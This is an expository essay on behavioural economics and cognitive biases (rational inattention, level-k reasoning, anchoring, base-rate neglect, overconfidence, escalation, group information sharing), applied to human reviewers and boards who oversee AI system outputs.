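Dean and Neligh tested whether people choose how much to look. In standard signal detection theory, people can move their criterion but not improve their evidence, so giving them an extra option can never make them choose an existing one more often. The experiment offered 28 students a safe option worth 50 points and a second option worth slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. When there were 51, students picked the second option only 28% of the time, presumably because a few extra points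 weren't worth the counting. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51, which gave students a stronger reason to look. Those who looked and found 51 red balls had a reason to take the second option, and its share rose to 56%. Neither the plain logit rule nor a fixed level of skill can produce that result. It also implies that a reviewer's hit rate depends partly on how the job rewards looking.

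Larger rewards improved accuracy much less than the theory predicts. In another experiment, 52 students earned between 5 and 95 points for a right answer, with each point adding to their chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose with the reward, as predicted, but only from 67% to 75%. The choices of 81% of the students did not significantly conflict with the general idea that people weigh payoffs against some cost of information, but this test is easy to pass because it mostly requires that accuracy not fall as rewards rise.

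The entropy version of the model fits these results poorly. With two equally likely answers, it predicts that the log odds of being right equal the reward divided by κ. Accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies a κ of about 7, and with that κ the model predicts fewer than two mistakes per million answers for 95 points. Students actually got one in four wrong at that reward, which implies a κ of about 86. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because some students were nearly perfect at every reward and others were always guessing. But the pattern also appeared within individual students. Of 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same student, 66 showed accuracy rising significantly more slowly than the model predicts, and 8 showed it rising significantly faster.

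So a κ fitted at one reward did not hold at another, even with the same people and the same coloured balls. An employer who used a κ measured at low stakes to predict the effect of a bonus would greatly overestimate it.

The prediction that people stop looking did only a little better. Dean and Neligh first measured how sure each student became when the two answers were equally likely, then made one answer more likely. A student who had become 70% sure should stop looking when told that one answer has a 75% chance, and always pick that answer. At each of the three base rates tested, only about 30% of the students who should have stopped did so, judging by the point estimates. Among those who should have kept looking, between 0% and 13% stopped. The crossing points in the reviewer example are therefore better read as the region where checking starts to look pointless than as an exact threshold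 at κ = 11.9.

People also made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to 50 than when it was far from it. The entropy model rules this out because it treats all distinctions with the same payoffs as equally hard to make. It predicts that a reviewer would be equally likely to catch a missing page and a misplaced decimal point if both were equally serious. Dean and Neligh got a better fit from models that let some cases be harder to tell apart and let accuracy respond less to rewards. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) develops a family of such models. Using them in a new setting requires estimating each extra parameter there as well.

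Rewards do not improve performance on every task. In Sims's 2003 version of the model, people have a fixed capacity for information, which they can redirect but not enlarge. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found strong evidence against a fixed capacity when people judged the colours of balls, recognised shapes or counted, but no such evidence when they judged the size of an angle. Looking at an angle for longer may not help much. If some review tasks are like this, paying reviewers more for accuracy will help little on those tasks, and a better tool, like a protractor for angles, will help more.

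Choice data from one setting cannot show whether a reviewer is erratic or economising on effort. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention with a suitable information cost can produce the same choices as any of a large class of random-choice models, including logit. The two explanations can be distinguished only when something changes, such as the base rate or the list of options, which is also when someone would want to use the model to make a prediction.

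### Thinking a few steps ahead

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people have correct beliefs about how others behave but make errors in their own choices. Level-k models instead assume that people choose well given their beliefs but underestimate how far ahead others are thinking.

The standard example is a guessing game. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to do that and says 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level-1 and says 22, a level-3 player says 15, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to say 0.

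Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the early 1990s. First-round guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and almost nobody guessed 0. With an average of 37, the winning number is about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 and expected everyone else to do the same would have lost. Guesses fell when the same group played again, which is a reason to trust level-k models mainly for unfamiliar situations.

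The models' accuracy depends on what they assume about level 0. A uniform random guess is a natural starting point for numbers between 0 and 100, but most real situations have no such obvious starting point, and a theorist who can choose one after seeing the results can explain many different outcomes. A person's level also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber estimated the levels of the same people in two families of games and found no correlation between them. A guessing game would therefore be a poor way to screen for reviewers who will notice when a supplier is trying to mislead them.

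Reasoning about what other people know may be even harder than reasoning about what they will do. In experiments by Spurlino, an economist at New York University, players deciding how much to learn almost entirely ignored how much their opponents were likely to learn, though they responded sensibly when told how their opponents behaved. Spurlino attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what other people know.

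### What an interested party leaves out

Overseers often depend on information from someone who wants their approval. Suppose a supplier knows its product's quality, which is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The supplier wants the buyer to think well of the product. It can disclose the number or keep quiet, but it cannot lie.

A naive buyer infers nothing from a supplier's silence and assumes average quality, 3. Suppliers with a 1 or a 2 then keep quiet, and the rest disclose. A buyer who thinks one step further realises this and assumes that silent suppliers average 1.5. A supplier with a 2 then does better to disclose, so only those with a 1 keep quiet. A buyer who completes this reasoning assumes the worst about anything left out, and a supplier facing such buyers gains nothing by hiding any quality above 1. Some economists have concluded from this that markets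 need little compulsory disclosure.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which a sender held private information and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender chose to disclose. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

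Receivers' actions closely followed the beliefs they reported, so random errors in choosing are not the main explanation. Their beliefs were too generous. This counts against quantal response equilibrium, which assumes correct beliefs, and fits level-k models, in which people stop reasoning a step too soon.

The excess trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. If a supplier reports a diagnostic tool's accuracy for adults but not for children, an official who buys the tool may not learn for years how it performs on children. Until then, the official is in the same position as Jin and colleagues' receivers without feedback. Telling officials to be more sceptical may help a little, but if suppliers had to report accuracy for every age group, officials would not have to interpret missing figures.

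## Heuristics and systematic errors in judging evidence

Rational inattention assumes that people limit how much they learn but interpret what they do learn by Bayes' rule. Fifty years of experiments suggest that they often don't follow that rule. In the most influential work, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) argued that people answer hard questions about probability with a few simple heuristics. They compared these to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but in poor visibility it makes objects seem further away than they are.

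### Representativeness

People often judge whether something belongs to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. Tversky and Kahneman called this the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is useful evidence, but it doesn't depend on how common the category is, so people who rely on it will overestimate the chance that something belongs to a rare category it resembles.

In one experiment, people read personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any sketch, the odds of an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high in the first group. The average answers were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. People who got no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%.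 But when a sketch fitted both professions equally well, both groups answered 50%, as if an uninformative sketch made the base rate (the share of engineers in the pool) irrelevant. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reports that later experiments with uninformative sketches had mixed results. With informative sketches the effect has replicated many times, though people usually underweight the base rate rather than ignore it.

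Judging by resemblance also leads people to neglect sample size. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one-third are another, and people must judge whether red is the more common colour. Most people think that 4 reds in 5 draws are stronger evidence for red than 12 in 20, because the proportion is higher. The correct odds for red are 8 to 1 from the small sample and 16 to 1 from the large one. Someone comparing two AI systems on test sets of different sizes could easily make the same mistake.

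Medical training offers limited protection against neglecting base rates. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%. Eleven people gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

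### Availability

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Common things are usually easier to recall, but so are famous, recent and shocking ones, and people tend to overestimate how common those are. People who heard a list of men's and women's names thought it contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names.

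Most people also believe, wrongly, that r is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. This result has held up well. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, records a 2016 repeat with about 2,900 people, in which the average answer was half a standard deviation in the wrong direction. But Tversky and Kahneman had picked five consonants that are more common in third place. Most consonants are more common in first place, so the heuristic would have done better on a random selection of letters.

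It is less clear that the feeling of ease drives such judgements. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves less assertive than people asked to recall six, presumably because finding twelve was hard. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication can explain all 200 significant results in this literature, and notes that the only registered replication found no support for the effect.

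Recent cases seem to influence doctors. Dan Ly, a physician and economist, studied emergency doctors who had just diagnosed a blood clot in a patient's lung. Over the next ten days, they tested other patients for clots about 15% more often than usual, even though one patient's clot is almost no evidence that the next patient has one. They then returned to their normal rate.

People may also see patterns that the cases in front of them don't contain. Loren and Jean Chapman showed volunteers drawings of people alongside the diagnoses of made-up psychiatric patients. The volunteers greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two went together less often than they would by chance. A reviewer who is sure that clumsy prose goes with factual errors could likewise keep finding support for that belief in outputs where the two are unrelated.

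### Anchoring

When people estimate a quantity, a number they have just considered pulls their answer towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw a 10 and 45% for people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

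Anchoring affects professionals too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson inspect a house and read a thick packet of information that differed only in the asking price. The agents valued the house at about $67,800 on average when the asking price was $65,900, and at about $75,200 when it was $83,900. The gap between their valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for students. Not all of this is error, because an asking price carries some information about a house. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested an anchor that carried no information about the case, by having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.8 months.

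Anchoring is among the best-supported effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results, finds a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between estimates made after high and low anchors, and the gap stays large after correcting for extensive publication bias. The effect is weak or absent when people happen to see a number but don't compare it with the quantity they are estimating. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) also finds anchoring across legal experiments. The 53 studies in *Anchoring in economics* point to a moderate effect on the prices at which people would buy or sell something, smaller than early experiments suggested. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues could not reliably measure individuals' susceptibility even with more than 50,000 estimates,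 so employers can't easily screen for it.

Anchoring also distorts judgements about tasks with many steps. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough. An overseer who knows that an AI agent gets each step right 95% of the time may likewise be surprised that it completes only 60% of ten-step tasks without a mistake.

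### Confirmation bias

People often judge evidence by how well it fits what they already believe and neglect how well it fits the alternatives, which pushes them further towards their current belief. This bias can affect both what they look for and how they interpret what they find. In 2011 Rebecca Mendel and colleagues gave 75 psychiatrists a case that at first suggested the wrong diagnosis, and let them choose what to read next. Only 13% chose mostly information that supported their first diagnosis, but 70% of those ended up wrong, compared with 47% of those who searched evenly and 27% of those who looked mainly for contrary information. That 13% is about ten people, and the psychiatrists who searched more carefully may have been better diagnosticians anyway.

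In the classic experiment on interpretation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty one study that found it deterred murder and another that found the opposite. After a brief summary of a study, both camps moved towards its conclusion. After reading the details and criticisms, people who disliked the conclusion went back to their old view, and by the end both camps said their views had hardened. Benjamin notes that critics have found this hardening when people report how much their views have changed, but not when researchers compare their views before and after. Distrusting a study with an unlikely conclusion can also be sensible.

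Simpler experiments remove that ambiguity by having people guess which of two urns a series of balls comes from. In 1967, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold found that people changed their estimates more after balls that supported their current guess than after balls that went against it. Of three more recent tests by economists, one found the same bias and two did not. In 1969, Pitz found that the bias almost disappeared when people could no longer see their previous answer. A review screen could easily hide previous answers, but another experiment that year did not find that hiding them reduced the bias.

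If confirmation bias is strong enough, more evidence may not correct a wrong belief. In Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's 1999 model, people sometimes misread evidence against their belief as support for it. Suppose each piece of evidence points the right way 60% of the time, and someone with a wrong belief misreads a share q of the contrary pieces. That person sees support 0.4 + 0.6q of the time, which is more than half when q is above one-sixth. The wrong belief then tends to strengthen as evidence accumulates, and the person may never abandon it.

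### Measuring the errors

In 1980 the economist David Grether put such errors into a form that others could estimate. He took logarithms of Bayes' rule and gave each part a weight:

ln(odds after the evidence) = c·ln(likelihood ratio) + d·ln(prior odds)

The prior odds come from the base rate. For a Bayesian, c and d both equal 1. People with c below 1 learn too little from evidence, and people with d below 1 neglect base rates. Experiments can isolate c by making the two possibilities equally likely at the start, which makes the second term zero.

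For example, suppose one urn is 70% red and the other 30% red, and 8 of 12 balls drawn from one of them are red. The chance that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but people usually say 70% or 80%. Benjamin pooled data from 16 papers and estimated an average c of 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. After a single ball, c averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. The estimate of d was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment. So people tend to underweight both the evidence and the base rate.

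People can underweight evidence and still often jump to conclusions, because someone who neglects the base rate can be swayed too far by one striking fact even if c is somewhat below 1. People also overreact to weak evidence. In experiments by Dale Griffin and Tversky (1992), people saw twelve balls drawn from one of two urns, ten of them red. If the urns were 60% and 25% red, people put the chance that the balls came from the redder urn at 90%, but the correct figure was 99.9%. If the urns were 60% and 50% red, they said 85%, but the correct figure was 80%.

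Some of the apparent caution may be reluctance to state a probability near 0 or 1, but that can't explain all of it. People were less confident after drawing ten reds in seventeen than after three in three, though the two samples are equally strong evidence when the urns are mirror images, since reds outnumber the other colour by three in both. Because c varies so much with the sample and the urns, applying a value from one experiment elsewhere is no safer than doing the same with λ or κ.

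### Base-rate neglect in a thousand outputs

In the running example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a rejection by the reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 16. A manager who learns of a rejection should think the output 25% likely to be wrong. If the manager's d is 0.6 and c is 1, the manager treats the prior odds of 1 to 49 as if they were about 1 to 10, and the estimate rises to 61%. A manager who ignores the base rate altogether will estimate 94%.

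Now suppose the reviewer makes the same mistake. The reviewer still rejects any output that seems more than 5% likely to be wrong, and the evidence follows the same bell curves as before.

| Weight on the base rate (d) | Errors caught (of 20) | Good outputs rejected (of 980) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 49 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 18.6 | 156 | 182 |
| 0 | 19.8 | 467 | 470 |

When d is 0.6, an output with no evidence for or against it seems about 9% likely to be wrong, so the reviewer rejects it. When d is 0, reviewing leads to a greater loss than the 380 from accepting every output unread.

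These figures apply better to a reviewer who has read the error rate in a manual than to one who has learned it from thousands of outputs. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* finds two distinct groups of people, one that largely ignores base rates and one that uses them almost perfectly, so a d of 0.6 may describe very few people.

The wording of the information also matters. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a Green cab caused an accident. The chance that the cab was Green is 41%, but 36% of people in one study answered 80%, ignoring the base rate. Far fewer people ignored it when Tversky and Kahneman instead said that Blue cabs were involved in 85% of accidents, which makes the figure seem to be about bad driving. Reviewers might therefore make better use of an error rate if they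 also knew what made the system fail.

Base-rate neglect can make people less confident in a hypothesis after they see evidence that favours it. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people began with a 90% chance that a hypothesis was true. They then saw ten signals, of which six favoured it and four did not. Their confidence should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Similarly, an overseer with good reason to trust a system could trust it less after a mildly reassuring audit.

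### Are these errors?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that heuristics were generally useful but sometimes led to severe and systematic errors. The errors are predictable in direction, persist when people are paid for accuracy, and occur among professionals too. The main objection is that "representativeness", one of these heuristics, is vague enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people agree about which descriptions resemble which categories, so a researcher can measure resemblance first and then use it to predict people's judgements. That works for personality sketches but is less helpful for a new kind of case, such as an AI-written proof.

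The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed whether many of these errors are errors. In the best-known case, 142 students read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. 85% of them judged that she was more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller", although the first can't be more likely than the second. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer argues that most such answers don't violate probability theory, partly because on some views probability applies to frequencies and not to single cases like Linda. Even if that view is right, it doesn't cover a reviewer estimating what share of 1,000 outputs are wrong, because that share is a frequency.

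Gigerenzer's practical point, that people judge probabilities better from counts than from percentages, is more useful. In 1998 he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave doctors diagnostic problems in one of the two formats, with counts written as, for example, "10 of every 1,000 women". The doctors solved 10% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with counts. Counts reduce base-rate neglect but don't eliminate it. Vague wording alone also doesn't explain the Linda effect, which Cheng, Fong and colleagues replicated in a preregistered study of 1,032 people.

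### When ignoring information helps

Gigerenzer argues more broadly that simple rules can beat complex ones. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. A person using it goes through the cues from most to least reliable (is it the capital? does it have a top football team?), stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities, and ignores the rest.

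In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, including house prices and school dropout rates. They compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together. On the data used to fit them, regression got 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression 7.7. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from results like these that using less information and computation can improve accuracy.

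The explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance, the two parts of average squared error. When a rule learns from data, its bias is its average error over many samples, and its variance is how much its predictions change with the sample it learns from. In *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, Collins gives the example of someone who uses school colours to help predict dropout rates. The colours may improve the fit to past data by chance, but they will make predictions worse.

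Suppose a reviewer handles ten types of document. The AI system's error rate averages 10% across the types, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The reviewer can estimate a separate rate for each type or use one overall rate. The table gives the average squared error of each estimate, in squared percentage points.

| Outputs seen of each type | Separate rates | One overall rate |
|---|---|---|
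| 20 | 45 | 13 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

With 20 outputs of each type, the reviewer does much better by ignoring the type, because the separate rates are mostly noise, but with 200 of each it is better to use the separate rates.

But a compromise is more accurate than either. With 20 outputs of each type, giving the type's own rate a fifth of the weight and the overall rate the rest lowers the error to about 12. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love similarly showed that heuristics like take-the-best are extreme cases of statistical methods that give some of the information less weight, and that intermediate methods usually performed best. Ordinary regression was a weak benchmark for take-the-best. Take-the-best also needs a ranking of the cues, which somebody has to learn from data. In a 2003 experiment by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks, only a third of participants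 followed all its steps.

Brighton (2020) goes further and argues that when people can't quantify the uncertainty, they should judge a method by how well it predicts, not by whether it is optimal. This argument fits an overseer facing a brand-new system better than it fits the running example, where the error rate and the losses are known.

### Biases as a good use of limited thought

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths keep the assumption that people optimize, but apply it to how people think. In their view, which they call resource rationality, people use the mental strategy whose benefit most exceeds the effort of computing it. This resembles rational inattention, except that it counts the effort of working something out rather than the effort of taking in information.

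Anchoring is their clearest case. Suppose someone would settle on 35% for the African countries question given unlimited time. They start at the number on the wheel, and each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining gap between their estimate and 35%. If a step is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by more than 2 points, they stop once the gap is 10 points or less. Starting from 65%, they stop at about 45%, and starting from 10%, at about 27%. The median estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were 45% and 25%.

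The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a different cost per step would have fitted different medians. Resource rationality makes a testable prediction only when the researcher measures the cost separately or says how the bias should change with the stakes. The evidence on stakes is mixed. Payment did not reduce anchoring in the wheel experiment, but Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that it makes people adjust further when they know which direction to adjust. Whether people adjust step by step is also in doubt, since *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they adjust from an anchor in one direction.

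With Ming Hsu, Lieder and Griffiths extended the idea to availability. A person who has time to imagine only a few outcomes is right to include disasters, because those matter most to the decision. But if they then estimate how common disasters are from what came to mind, the estimate will be too high. An overseer who keeps thinking of one terrible failure may therefore choose sensibly what to check but estimate the error rate poorly. The theory explains the wheel of fortune result less well, since a sensible thinker could start from a better number with no extra effort.

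### When the system changes

The three positions lead to different predictions about what happens when the system an overseer reviews changes. Suppose a reviewer has learned that wrong answers usually cite sources that don't exist, and the developer then releases a version that always cites real sources but more often draws the wrong conclusion from them.

On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the reviewer will keep looking for outputs that resemble the old mistakes. Telling the reviewer the new error rate will have little effect, while a single embarrassing failure of the new kind may influence their judgment too much. Paying the reviewer for accuracy won't help much unless they also learn what the new mistakes look like.

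In Gigerenzer's approach, how well a reviewer judges evidence depends on the rule they use. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the bias–variance dilemma*, present heuristics as a way to make accurate inferences from few observations in a world that may change. A reviewer with a simple rule does need fewer cases to learn a new one when the old one stops working. But a rule that checks only the sources fails completely once fake sources disappear, while a checklist of ten weaker cues would lose only one of them.

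If Lieder and Griffiths are right about resource rationality, the reviewer will adapt when the expected benefit of working out a new method exceeds the effort. Reviewers should adapt sooner when the stakes are higher and when they learn promptly about errors they missed. An employer could test the effect of stakes by offering half the reviewers a bonus for accuracy after a new release, while giving everyone the same feedback. If the bonus made no difference even to reviewers who could tell what had changed, that would count against the theory.

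## Errors in executive and group decisions

Most of the people in those experiments judged alone and answered to nobody. In a company or public agency, a decision usually begins as one person's forecast, becomes a funded plan, and passes through meetings where colleagues can raise doubts. Each step can expose one person's mistake or make it worse.

### Forecasts that are too sure

From 2001, researchers at Duke University asked the chief financial officers of American companies every quarter to forecast the return of the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure that they saw a 1-in-10 chance of the return falling below, and a high figure that they saw a 1-in-10 chance of it exceeding. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, the return would have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial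 Miscalibration*, found that it did so only 36% of the time, in more than 13,300 forecasts over ten years.

That percentage is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. In early 2008, the ranges of all 280 respondents missed the actual return. The width of the ranges is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the market then performed. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey data in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found an average width of 14.3 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spans 40.6 points.

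This kind of overconfidence differs from optimism, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. Finance chiefs who missed widened their next range by only 2 points on average, and by their ninth miss they had stopped widening it. Boutros and colleagues show that a Bayesian who initially believed firmly that the market is calm would behave in much the same way.

The executives who forecast the narrowest ranges for the stock market were also too sure about their own firms' projects, and their firms invested and borrowed more. Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that the overconfidence caused the spending.

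Chief executives can also overrate the value they create. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, judged executives' confidence by when they cashed in their stock options. A chief executive's pay and reputation already depend on one company, so a cautious one should cash in valuable options well before they expire. The study classed executives who held on until the final year as overconfident. In 394 large American firms, these executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition, which would turn a 10% chance into about 15%. When they announced a bid, their company's shares lost 0.9% on average over three days, compared with 0.12% for other bidders.

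Neither inside knowledge nor a taste for risk explains well why these executives held their options. They typically lost money by waiting, which counts against inside knowledge, and they favoured cash deals and targets in other industries, which would be unusual choices for people who enjoy risk. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option-based measure with assessments from four-hour interviews. The option-holders scored lower on listening and openness to criticism, as one would expect of overconfident people, but only nine of the 67 chief executives were option-holders.

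Overconfident executives overinvest when their company has plenty of cash and needs nobody else's agreement. But Malmendier and Tate (2015) explain in *Behavioral CEOs* that these executives hesitate to sell new shares to pay for a project, because they overrate their company and so think its shares are too cheap. Some studies also find that their firms innovate more, so a board may have good reason to hire an overconfident executive.

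### Why projects cost more than planned

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took about 55. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the fallacy to a form of base-rate neglect, in which planners add up the steps of their own plan and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out.

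Large projects overrun too. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 96% for dams, 40% for railways and 24% for roads. But some of those forecasts may have been dishonest. His earlier paper, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects and concluded that lying explained the underestimates better than error did. One engineer told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both error and lying occur, and that lying matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

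*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can arise even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose five projects would each really cost 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. A government that picks the project with the lowest estimate will expect to pay about 83 on average but will pay 100, an overrun of about 21%. Most of the estimates that were too high belong to projects that nobody built, so they don't appear in the statistics. An average overrun therefore doesn't prove that forecasters were optimistic or lying.

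The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) found that estimates for Swedish projects rose by almost 60% on average between entry into the national plan and readiness to build. After the final go-ahead, costs rose by only about 4%. The government could in principle cancel a project whose estimate had risen sharply, but it rarely did.

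One remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts from the final costs of similar projects. Eliasson cites evidence that overruns fell after the UK adopted it, and after Norway brought in outside reviews of cost estimates. But adding the same percentage to every estimate leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so a government may still choose the wrong ones. To choose better, it also has to drop projects when their costs rise.

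### Good money after bad

Dropping a project means accepting a loss. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, also from 1979, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, rather than by the wealth they end up with. Their 1992 estimates give this value function:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before.

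Suppose a manager has spent $100 million on a project that is worthless as it stands. Spending another $100 million would bring a 48% chance of earning back the full $200 million and a 52% chance of getting nothing. Continuing would lose a further $4 million on average. The table applies the value function to two such managers, one who counts gains and losses from today and one who counts them from the start of the project.

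| Reference point | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Chance of success needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | −39.7 | 69% |
| Start of the project | −129.5 | −123.9 | 46% |

Someone who cared only about the average result would need a 50% chance. The manager who counts from today treats failure as a fresh loss and stops. The other has already lost $100 million, so stopping makes that loss certain, while continuing offers a way back to zero. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which would make continuing look even better to the second manager.)

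Barry Staw's 1976 experiment suggested that personal responsibility also matters. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the initial choice between the divisions, while others were told that a predecessor had made it. They then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups, including students who had inherited a bad choice, gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million.

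Both groups that received bad news knew of the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference between them. Staw proposed that people keep investing to justify their earlier decision. But students who had chosen a division presumably thought it was the better one, and may still have had some reason to think so.

That objection does not apply to evidence from real mergers. In some deals the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise in the stock market before completion makes the purchase more expensive for reasons unrelated to its quality. Marius Guenzel found that buyers whose costs rose this way were less likely to sell the acquired business later, mainly while the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) cites this work as evidence that executives' biases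 can persist.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalated more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more, and less when they had information about other uses for the money. Changing the decision maker may also reduce escalation. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers also have a selfish reason to recognise bad loans, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors.

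Persisting with a project is sometimes right. If it needs another $10 million and will then be worth $30 million, finishing it makes sense whatever it has cost so far. Other people can exploit a reluctance to stop. Flyvbjerg quotes the film director Elia Kazan, who tried to start shooting quickly so that the studio would have spent too much to pull out.

### What groups talk about

Groups can fail to use information that is split among their members. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The full evidence favored one candidate. When every member had all the evidence, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave each member only some of the candidate's good points, though the group as a whole still had all the evidence. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate.

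Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four people know will come up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

and a fact that only one person knows will come up 30% of the time. Doubling the group to eight raises the first figure to 94% and leaves the second at 30%. Now imagine a board deciding whether to release an AI system. All its members have read the same reassuring summary, and each of four specialists knows of a different fault. On the same assumption, the board will hear about only 1.2 of the four faults on average, and about a quarter of the time it will hear of none.

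Sharing all the facts does not guarantee a good decision, though. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that confirmation bias often makes people stick with a wrong first preference even after they receive all the information. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups whose information was scattered among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

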